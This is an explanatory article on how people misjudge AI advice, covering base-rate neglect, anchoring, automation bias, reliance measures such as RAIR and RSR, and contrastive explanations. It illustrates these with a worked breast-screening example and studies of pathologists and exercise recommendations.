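# Contrasting alternatives, reference figures and stated uncertainty as interventions against judgement errors in AI-assisted decisions

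## The judgement errors and the three interventions

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI's recommendation, prediction or written answer. A radiologist makes one when reading a scan with a computed risk score beside it, as does someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor. Since the 1970s, psychologists have catalogued systematic mistakes in how people judge uncertain things, and people make the same mistakes when part of the judgement comes from a machine. Researchers have tried to reduce these mistakes with interventions that change what the person sees or when they see it. Three interventions recur: an alternative to the AI's answer, a reference figure such as the frequency of a disease, and a statement of how uncertain the AI's output is.

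Suppose a doctor works at a breast-screening clinic where one woman in a hundred has cancer, and an AI scores every scan as high or low risk. The AI gives a high score to 80% of the women with cancer and a low score to 90% of the women without it. Both rates come from a textbook mammography example in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). If the next scan scores high, that woman's chance of having cancer is about 7%, because among a thousand women screened, 8 with cancer and 99 without it would get a high score.

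The doctor can make several judgement errors. She may mistake the 80% detection rate in the AI's manual for the woman's own chance of cancer. Or she may know that 80% is too high but lower her estimate only to 50%. She might have thought less of the AI if the manual had given a 20% miss rate instead. If the family history already made her suspect cancer, she may search the scan for signs of it and hardly consider a harmless cyst that would look the same. She may ignore the score because she is too sure of her own reading of the scan, or rely on the score alone because she is used to good ones. If a colleague overrode a high score last month and that patient turned out to be ill, she may resolve never to override one, however good the colleague's reasons were.

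### The errors and their origins

Mistaking the 80% for the woman's own risk is an example of base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to the base rate. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the relevant group, before anything is known about the particular case. In the classic account, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people judge uncertain things by heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement. With the representativeness heuristic, people judge the probability that something belongs to a class by how much it resembles that class. For example, when people are told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, they think he is likely to be a librarian, although farmers far outnumber librarians.

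In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group heard that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave practically the same answers. Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but when they read one written to carry no information, both groups judged the probability to be 50%. Showing the base rate on a screen may therefore not be enough to prevent base-rate neglect, since these participants had the figure and knew how to use it.

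Working down from 80% and stopping too soon is an example of anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a first value and their final estimate stays too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

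Anchoring on an AI's estimate is harder to judge than anchoring on a number from a wheel of fortune, because the AI's estimate is a better starting point. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's figure in view. The AI's figure weighed almost as heavily in the final estimates as the experts' own first estimates did, and more heavily under time pressure. But Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when moving halfway would generally be sensible for independent and well-meant advice. The experts also did better with the AI than without it. A strong pull towards the AI's number may therefore be good use of advice rather than an error,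 and the weight alone is not enough to tell which.

Overconfidence in one's own judgement means being surer than one's record warrants. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman collected, it fell outside about 30% of the time, for both novices and sophisticated judges. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring, because people start from their best guess and do not widen the range far enough on either side.

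The framing effect, which Tversky and Kahneman studied in later work, is a change in judgement that follows a change in wording when the facts stay the same. For example, people often respond differently to "90% survive" and "10% die", although both describe the same result. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Sending a woman with a 7% risk for a biopsy can be sound, even though more than nine in ten such biopsies will find nothing. A clinic that graded its doctors on results alone would discourage them from ordering these biopsies.

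Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, trace its history through a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in the 1960s. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing further triples. The rule was "ascending numbers". People who suspected a narrower rule tended to propose triples that fitted it, such as 3, 5, 7. They heard that these obeyed the rule, but did not learn that their own guess was too narrow. A doctor who looks only for signs of cancer tests her suspicion in the same way. Checking an AI's answer does not always protect against this bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and let them research the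 questions online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is right and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in aviation. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong output. Rosbach and colleagues counted an error of commission only when an expert first made a correct estimate alone and then replaced it with the AI's wrong one. This happened in about 7% of cases, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

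People who seem to trust an AI too much may sometimes just be saving effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected wrong labels less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The second finding fits automation bias as psychologists define it, but the first would appear even among people who did not overestimate the AI and only wanted to avoid the extra work.

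### Gigerenzer's reply

Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "usually effective", but the heuristics and biases research that grew out of their work concentrated on the failures. In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became its best-known critic. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, lists an exchange of papers from 1991 to 1996 in which Kahneman and Tversky defended the reality of what they called cognitive illusions. Gigerenzer argues that a shortcut has to be judged against the setting in which people use it. Where information is scarce and the future is uncertain, a simple rule that ignores much of the data can predict as well as or better than an elaborate calculation.

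Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that researchers often diagnose a bias where there is none. One of his examples is the "hot hand", the belief among basketball players and coaches that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. A 1985 study of 26 shooters called this belief an illusion because, after a run of hits, the players hit and missed about equally often. But in a short series of fair coin tosses, the average proportion of heads right after a run of heads is below one half. The even split among the shooters was therefore a sign of a hot hand, and a later reanalysis put the gain at 11 percentage points. A coach who believed the 1985 study and told the team to stop passing to a player on a streak would have lost points.

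He makes a similar case for framing. Two logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. A surgeon who chooses to say "90% survive" may be hinting at a recommendation, and a patient who picks up the hint has understood the surgeon correctly. This defence is weaker for an AI display that takes its wording from a fixed template, because the wording then reflects nothing about the patient.

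Gigerenzer's third argument is that such errors have not been shown to do much harm. He cites a review that found very little evidence, even across hundreds of framing studies, that they harm people's health, wealth or happiness, though he concedes that this does not prove they are harmless. The argument is weaker for AI-assisted decisions. A pathologist who drops a correct tumour estimate for a wrong one has made an error that can be measured against the tissue rather than a rule of logic. Gigerenzer's warning about trying to correct such errors still applies. Following the AI's recommendation is itself a shortcut, and where the AI is more accurate than its user and the user cannot spot its mistakes, breaking the habit will produce more wrong decisions.

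### Reliance and calibration

Researchers tell a harmful shortcut from a useful one by comparing what a person did with whether the AI was right. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate all of these from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor can distrust an AI's score but act on it because she has no time to do otherwise, and the reliance of a doctor who trusts the score completely will look appropriate for as long as the AI is right. Of the 22 experiments in their review, they classed the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

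One person can commit both errors with the same AI. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice, half of which was wrong by design. In one condition, the AI was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. When participants started with a wrong diagnosis and this AI offered the correct one, they switched to it 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for an AI trained on balanced data. Yet the skewed advice also pulled them towards dengue, about doubling the odds of that diagnosis relative to the effect of the balanced AI's advice. A general warning to trust the system less might have weakened that pull, but it would not have helped participants accept the correct advice they were already rejecting.

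A forecaster is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right at that confidence, or P(event | stated probability = *p*) = *p* for every *p* it states. For example, of all the patients to whom a calibrated AI assigns a 30% risk, 30% are ill. People can be miscalibrated too, as the overly narrow ranges in Tversky and Kahneman's studies show. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. An AI that assigned a 1% risk to every woman at the screening clinic would be perfectly calibrated but would help nobody, because it would lack discrimination, the ability to separate the ill from the healthy. If the clinic's AI replaced "high" with 7% and "low" with 0.2%, it would have both calibration and discrimination.

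### The three interventions on the same scan

Beside the high score, the clinic's screen could name a benign cyst as an alternative and list which features of the image favour cancer over a cyst and which do not. This is a contrastive explanation, an explanation of why one answer is better than a named alternative, called the foil (here, the cyst). It is meant to reduce confirmation bias and anchoring on the first answer by getting the doctor to weigh two hypotheses instead of collecting support for one. To counter the framing effect, the screen could also show "finds 80 of 100 cancers" together with "misses 20 of 100", so that the doctor does not judge from one frame alone.

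A reference figure gives the doctor a number that people overlook when they judge by resemblance. The screen could show the base rate of 1%, the AI's track record at this clinic, or the result of combining the two: of 107 women with a high score, 8 have cancer. The doctor should then start from the figure for the group and adjust it for the individual. But somebody has to choose the reference class, which is the group of past cases from which a base rate comes. Women at this clinic, women of this age and women with this family history have different base rates. The figure can also become an anchor itself, so that the doctor adjusts too little when, for instance, a woman has a lump that makes her much more likely to have cancer than the average patient.

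A statement of uncertainty shows the doctor how much weight to give a particular AI output. It may be a probability, a range, or a prediction set, which is a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one in a stated share of cases. It is meant to prompt her to re-examine the scan when uncertainty is high and to let her rely on the AI when uncertainty is low. It therefore addresses automation bias and, when the AI is correct and its stated uncertainty is low, the doctor's overconfidence in her own judgement. All of this depends on calibration and on how she interprets the number. For example, 7% sounds like an all-clear, but it is seven times the risk of the average woman at the clinic.

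### Nudges and boosts

All three interventions change a display, and the doctor may be no better at judging risks once the display is gone. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges from boosts. A nudge, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, steers people's behaviour by changing the setting in which they choose, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. A boost, such as teaching employees a simple rule for spreading their savings, builds a competence that people can then use as they see fit.

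Gigerenzer's favourite boost addresses the doctor's problem. Only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could correctly say what a positive mammogram implies when given conditional probabilities, such as "80% of women with cancer test positive". After they had learned to turn such figures into natural frequencies, which are probabilities given as counts of cases, 87% could. Printing "8 of 107" on the clinic's screen applies the same idea to the display without changing the doctor's skill. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call such a change of format a short-term boost, and admit that it largely overlaps with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an educative nudge.

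Their practical test is to remove the intervention. If behaviour reverts, the intervention was probably a nudge; if the improvement lasts, it was more likely a boost. In one study they cite, people who had learned from a computer tutorial to translate probabilities into frequencies had lost none of the skill 15 weeks later. A nudge that people see every day can also create a lasting habit, so a doctor who has seen "8 of 107" beside a thousand scans might work out the figure herself when the clinic switches to an AI that does not print it.

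## How to find out which error people are making

The clinic needs to find out what its doctors are getting wrong before it changes its screen. Showing the base rate, for example, will do little for a doctor who already knows it but ignores the AI out of distrust. The usual method is to give the doctors old scans with a confirmed diagnosis. For each scan, the clinic records the doctor's answer before she sees the AI's, the AI's answer, her final answer and the confirmed diagnosis.

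The doctor's first answer is the easiest of these to leave out. Without it, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, researchers can't tell whether the AI changed her answer. If she and the AI both correctly answer "cancer", she may have followed the AI or seen the tumour herself. If both are wrong, the AI may have led her away from a correct diagnosis, or she may have been unable to make one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected the first and final answers in separate steps.

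Researchers can ask for the first answer just before they show the advice, or in an earlier session. Asking just before is easier, but committing to an answer may make people think harder than they would at work. An earlier session avoids this, but some answers will change by chance, because people do not always judge the same scan the same way twice. Researchers can measure how often that happens with a control group that answers twice without AI.

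### Relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn these records into two ratios. They leave out every case in which the first answer matched the AI's, since nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI. Relative AI-reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction that they need, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they stand by a right answer when the AI contradicts it:

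RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI

RSR = right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI

Suppose the clinic's doctors disagreed with the AI on 70 old scans. In 40 of them the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the doctors changed 22 of these answers, so RAIR is 22/40, or 0.55. In the other 30 the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept 18 of their answers, so RSR is 18/30, or 0.60. The doctors therefore under-relied on the AI 18 times and over-relied on it 12 times. A perfect score is 1 on both ratios, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will reach it in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern people could spot. When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can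 also disagree and both be wrong, and neither ratio includes those cases.

Neither ratio means much without the other. Suppose the clinic adds a line to the screen praising the AI's accuracy. The doctors now change 30 of the 40 wrong answers but keep only 10 of the 30 right ones. RAIR has risen to 0.75 and RSR has fallen to 0.33, while the number of right final answers is still 40 out of 70. The doctors trust the AI more and switch to its answer 50 times instead of 34, but they are no better at choosing when to switch.

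Such a shift can still help. If the AI had been right in 60 of the 70 disagreements, the same change in habits would have raised the number of right answers from 39 to about 48. But the gain would depend on the AI staying that accurate, and could turn into a loss if the clinic bought a new scanner whose images the AI read badly.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off of this kind. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based only on the features of the case, but lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are wide, and the two results use different comparison groups.

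Schemmer and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half of them saw the reviews with the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. RAIR was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without it. RSR was 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise in RAIR only just reached significance (p = 0.05) and RSR may have fallen by too little for the study to detect.

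A more direct test is whether the intervention increases reliance on the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test of explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on following the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). The test therefore provided no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Appropriate reliance can rise just because people follow the AI more often, if the AI is usually right.

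### The person, the AI and the two together

The next comparison is between the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In the first version of the clinic example, the doctors gave 40 right answers out of 70. They would have given 30 by ignoring the AI and 40 by always copying it, so the AI improved their accuracy, but their own judgement didn't improve on the AI's.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose the cases in which to follow it. They use this distinction to resolve a contradiction in experiments where people do better with an AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. That result seems to suggest that people rely on the AI too little, but they point out that researchers who count errors case by case often find that people lost most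 by accepting wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues start from an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. They then calculate how well this decision-maker would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. The drop in score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining gap between that lower score and the real people's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as shares of the largest possible improvement over the person alone or the AI alone, whichever scores better.

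Suppose an ideal decision-maker would get 55 of the clinic's 70 disagreements right, or 52 if forced to switch exactly 34 times, as the doctors did. The most anyone could gain over always copying the AI is then 15 right answers. The reliance loss is 3/15, or 0.2, and the discrimination loss is 12/15, or 0.8. Changing how much these doctors trust the AI could therefore recover at most a fifth of what they lose.

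Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so such an experiment is a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

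The ideal score is an estimate. When every case is a different image or text, no case repeats, so researchers can't measure how often each answer is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit by treating each outcome as if it had been predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

### Changing one thing at a time

None of these scores shows which mental shortcut led to a bad decision. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give every group the same cases but vary one thing between groups, and check whether the answers change when they should stay the same or stay the same when they should change.

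Researchers test for anchoring by varying an uninformative starting number, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel of fortune. The clinic could ask doctors to enter their own risk estimate on a slider that starts at 10% for half of them and 65% for the rest, and tell them that the starting position is random. Any lasting difference between the groups' estimates would be anchoring.

To test for framing, the clinic could tell half the doctors that the AI "finds 80 of 100 cancers" and the other half that it "misses 20 of 100". Gigerenzer objected that people may reasonably read a hint into the choice of words. The clinic could therefore tell both groups that a computer chose the wording at random, so that they have no good reason to read a hint into it.

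A test for base-rate neglect changes the base rate and keeps the scan and the AI's score the same. One group of doctors hears that one woman in a hundred at the clinic has cancer, and the other hears that one in ten has it. At the higher rate, out of a thousand women, 80 of the 100 with cancer and 90 of the 900 without it would get a high score. The chance of cancer after a high score is then 47%, compared with 7% at the lower rate. If doctors in both groups answer 80%, they have ignored the base rate. If the answers rise only from 7% in the first group to 20% in the second, the doctors have used it too little.

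Von Felten and colleagues used a weaker version of this test. They told participants that the common cold is the most prevalent human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe, then counted how often people chose each diagnosis. Before receiving any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The researchers took this as a sign of base-rate neglect. But the fictitious patients came from data with equal numbers of each disease, so people who read the symptoms well might have given similar answers. Changing the stated base rate for the same patients would have distinguished between the two explanations.

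Testing for automation bias requires wrong advice in known places and a group that works without the AI. If people accept the wrong advice, the next step is to vary the effort of rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied this effort in the label-checking experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, and people made fewer corrections when each one took extra work. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI, measured about a week earlier, predicted their performance better than anything else. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have done better because they were also more careful people.

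### Anchoring and automation bias among pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues took these measurements with professionals, and their experiment shows where the measurements can mislead. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. In the second round, they saw the AI's markings of individual cells as well as its figure. In each round, they judged half of the 20 images under a 10-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI instead of scripting its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

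Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

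The 7% rate of automation bias is 38 errors out of 560 cases, but the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right and so could not have caused this error. RSR uses only the cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the error rate among those cases must be higher than 7%.

The switches to the AI's side did more harm than good when judged by the 25% line. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Both results can hold because an estimate can move much closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of the line, as when the truth is 26% and an expert moves from 40% to 24%. Which result matters more depends on how the clinic uses the estimate.

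For anchoring, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who starts at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The formula is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the expert's first one, so Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted sum of the two. The experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates 0.44. Without the countdown the weights were 0.57 and 0.41, and with it they were 0.50 and 0.48.

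The experts were also partly able to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and still gave it a weight of 0.30 when it was further away.

The main weakness is that nobody rated the images twice without the AI. Some of the 38 right answers might have turned wrong anyway on a second viewing. Chance may also have inflated the 0.74, since an expert whose first estimate was far off would probably have come closer to the truth, and so to an accurate AI, on a second attempt. Randomly raising or lowering the AI's figure for the same image would have helped to separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

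### When the same behaviour has different causes

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao and colleagues, 2024), lay people judging skin-cancer cases first answered "cancer" in 59% of them, although they had heard that the base rate was 20%. People who neglect the base rate would do this, but so would people who know that cancer is unlikely and are afraid of missing it. That fear can be reasonable. If C is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed cancer, it is better to call a patient back whenever the chance of cancer exceeds C/(C + M). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so it is better to call back a woman with a 7% risk.

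The simplest way to separate the two causes is to ask for a probability as well as a decision. A doctor who puts the risk at 7% and orders a biopsy is being cautious, while one who puts it at 80% has probably neglected the base rate. Researchers can also pay participants equally for avoiding either kind of mistake, which should reduce over-calling caused by caution but not over-calling caused by a wrong estimate.

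Asking for only one of the two answers can mislead. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Their probabilities did not match their yes-or-no predictions in any consistent way, and they did better on the probabilities. Existing records of decisions are even harder to interpret. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that researchers usually don't know what doctors, judges or managers were trying to achieve or what information they had. For example, a doctor who seems to order too many biopsies may have felt lumps that aren't in the records.

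The remedy depends on which error, if any, people are making. A reference figure may help a doctor who overestimates the risk of cancer. A doctor who already knows the risk but is cautious will learn nothing new from it, and if she weighs a missed cancer sensibly, she isn't making an error. If the clinic thinks she orders too many biopsies, it needs to discuss with her how a false alarm harms the patient.

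People who ignore good advice may think too little of the AI or too much of themselves. RAIR is low in both cases, so RAIR alone doesn't show which error they are making. One way to find out is to ask them, after 20 cases, how many they think they got right alone and how many they think the AI got right, and to compare both guesses with the truth. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI. Such people need feedback on their own performance, because showing them the AI's track record doesn't address their mistaken belief about themselves.

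Another way is to give the same people two different AIs. Von Felten and colleagues' participants accepted far fewer correct answers from the AI trained on skewed data than from the one trained on balanced data. They also kept more of their own correct answers when the skewed-data AI gave wrong advice, with an average RSR of 0.75 compared with 0.58 for the balanced-data AI. A high opinion of their own skill cannot easily explain the gap, since the same people worked with both AIs. They probably lost trust in an AI that kept suggesting dengue, though some may have been reluctant to accept a diagnosis they knew to be very rare.

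Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, use pairs of AIs to look for double-counting, another cause of bad decisions. If a doctor and an AI both suspect cancer because of the same bright spot on a scan, the AI's agreement adds little, but the doctor may treat it as independent confirmation. In their model, a person weights her own evidence and the AI's, adds them up, and chooses the answer that the total favours. The ideal weights depend on how much evidence the two share. If the person and AI are equally capable, each side's evidence should have a weight of 1 when they share nothing and two-thirds when they share half. Someone who double-counts uses the same weights in both situations, so researchers can detect the error by having her work with two AIs whose evidence overlaps with hers to different degrees and comparing her decisions.

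Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight. In a simulation, giving it the ideal weight would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The overlap was too small to estimate double-counting well.

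People may have given the AI's evidence low weight because they distrusted the AI or because they overrated their own evidence. When a person only has to pick an answer, giving the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight leads to the same choice as giving one's own evidence four times its proper weight, so choices alone can't distinguish the two errors. Confidence ratings taken before the advice would help, because people who overrate their own evidence should already be too sure of their first answers.

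Distrust and double-counting can also partly cancel out, because a doctor who discounts the AI's advice gives less weight to their shared evidence when she counts it a second time. Raising her trust without dealing with the overlap could make her decisions worse. For double-counting, Kong and colleagues suggest training the AI to supply evidence that the person does not already have.

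## Showing a rival answer and the reasons for it

If the clinic finds that its doctors anchor on the AI's answer, or look only for signs of the disease they already suspect, an obvious remedy is to get them to consider another diagnosis. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Its two experiments examined how people weigh new evidence about social issues and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. In both, getting participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The researchers used direct instructions as well as materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. A screen can make a rival diagnosis more noticeable in the same way, without asking the doctor to write anything.

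### Reasons against the first answer

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether giving reasons against a suggested figure reduces anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He told half of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks, and the other half 5,000. Among experts who then simply gave their own estimate, those who heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average and those who heard the low figure at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. The other experts first had to say why the suggested figure might be wrong. Their averages were 3,130 and 2,783, so the gap was two-thirds smaller, at 347 marks. In earlier studies, warning people about anchors had not worked.

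Mussweiler and his co-authors' explanation is that people test an anchor by looking for reasons why it might be right. Someone who wonders whether the car is worth 5,000 marks thinks of its good points, and these come to mind most easily when they name their own price. Asking for reasons against the figure brings the rust and the mileage to mind as well.

The second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues shows a limit of the method. Students estimated the chance that a German politician would win an election or a nomination, after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Listing reasons why he would succeed raised their estimates and listing reasons why he would not lowered them, whichever figure they had seen. Listing reasons thus shifts a judgement whether or not it needs correcting, and the researchers note that considering the opposite can therefore make an accurate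 judgement worse. With an AI, a well-argued rival answer could lead people to reject good advice.

Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not learn the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Those who learned who won said they would have given the winner 58%. Students who first listed two ways the war could have gone differently said 54%, but those who had to list ten said 68%.

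The students found it hard to think of ten, and Sanna and colleagues think they took this difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation, because asking for 12 thoughts also increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. The evidence that asking for ten thoughts does harm is stronger than the evidence that asking for two helps, since the drop from 58% to 54% was not statistically significant.

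Asking the doctor on screen for ten reasons why the AI might be wrong could therefore leave her more convinced that it was right. If the AI supplies the reasons, she doesn't have to search for them, but she does less of the thinking herself.

### How to build a contrastive explanation

Most AI explanations give only the reasons for the AI's own answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) call these unilateral explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A clinician who had medication B in mind and sees the AI recommend A learns little from a list of A's merits, because B may share most of them. She needs a contrastive explanation, which gives the reasons for recommending A rather than B, the foil.

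The system has to predict the clinician's answer if it writes such an explanation without asking her for it. Buçinca and colleagues built a system that does this for the task of choosing an exercise for a fictional person. It has four parts: a model of the right answer, a model of the answer a person is likely to give, a comparison of the two, and a language model that puts the comparison into words.

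The first two parts work in the same way. Each scores an exercise by how well it fits the person on several features, such as intensity, building muscle, flexibility and whether the person likes to exercise in a group. It multiplies each fit by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum over all features of (weight × fit)

The two models differ only in their weights. The researchers fitted the model of the right answer to an exercise scientist's rankings of exercises for a series of fictional people, choosing the weights that best reproduced which of any two exercises ranked higher. They fitted the model of the likely human answer in the same way, using choices made by lay people online. The AI recommends the exercise that scores highest under the expert's weights. The foil is the exercise that scores highest under the lay weights, excluding the recommended one.

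The third part compares the two exercises feature by feature, using only the expert's weights:

difference = expert weight × fit of the recommendation − expert weight × fit of the foil

The recommendation is better on features with a positive difference, and the foil is better on those with a negative one. The explanation omits features with a difference of zero, which keeps it short.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She gets little exercise and likes indoor and group activities. The system recommends pilates and predicts that most people would choose resistance training. The following numbers are invented to show how that can happen. Suppose pilates has a fit of 0.5 for muscle and 1 for flexibility, resistance training has 1 and 0, and the two are equal on everything else. Lay people give muscle a weight of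 4 and flexibility a weight of 1, so resistance training beats pilates by 4 to 3. The expert's weights are 2 and 3, which reverses the order:

| | Muscle | Flexibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates (recommendation) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 |
| Resistance training (foil) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| Difference | −1 | +3 | +2 |

The language model, GPT-4, received Natalie's description, the two exercises and the features on which each was better. It wrote that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. It could add linking facts, such as its explanation of how pilates lengthens the muscles, but it could not choose the exercises or the features. One of the researchers checked all the explanations and found no serious fabrications, though the model occasionally mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences.

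### Better learning but no fewer errors

Buçinca and colleagues tested these explanations on 628 people. Participants chose exercises for five fictional people on their own, then for 14 more under one of five conditions, then for another five on their own. One group had no AI, and another had an AI that gave unilateral explanations. The other three had an AI that gave contrastive explanations, which compared its choice with the predicted human answer, a random exercise or the answer the participant had just given, depending on the group. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases.

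| Condition | Later accuracy without AI | Accuracy during the task | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Participant's own answer as foil | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Random foil | 0.41 | not given here | 0.54 |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | not given here | – |

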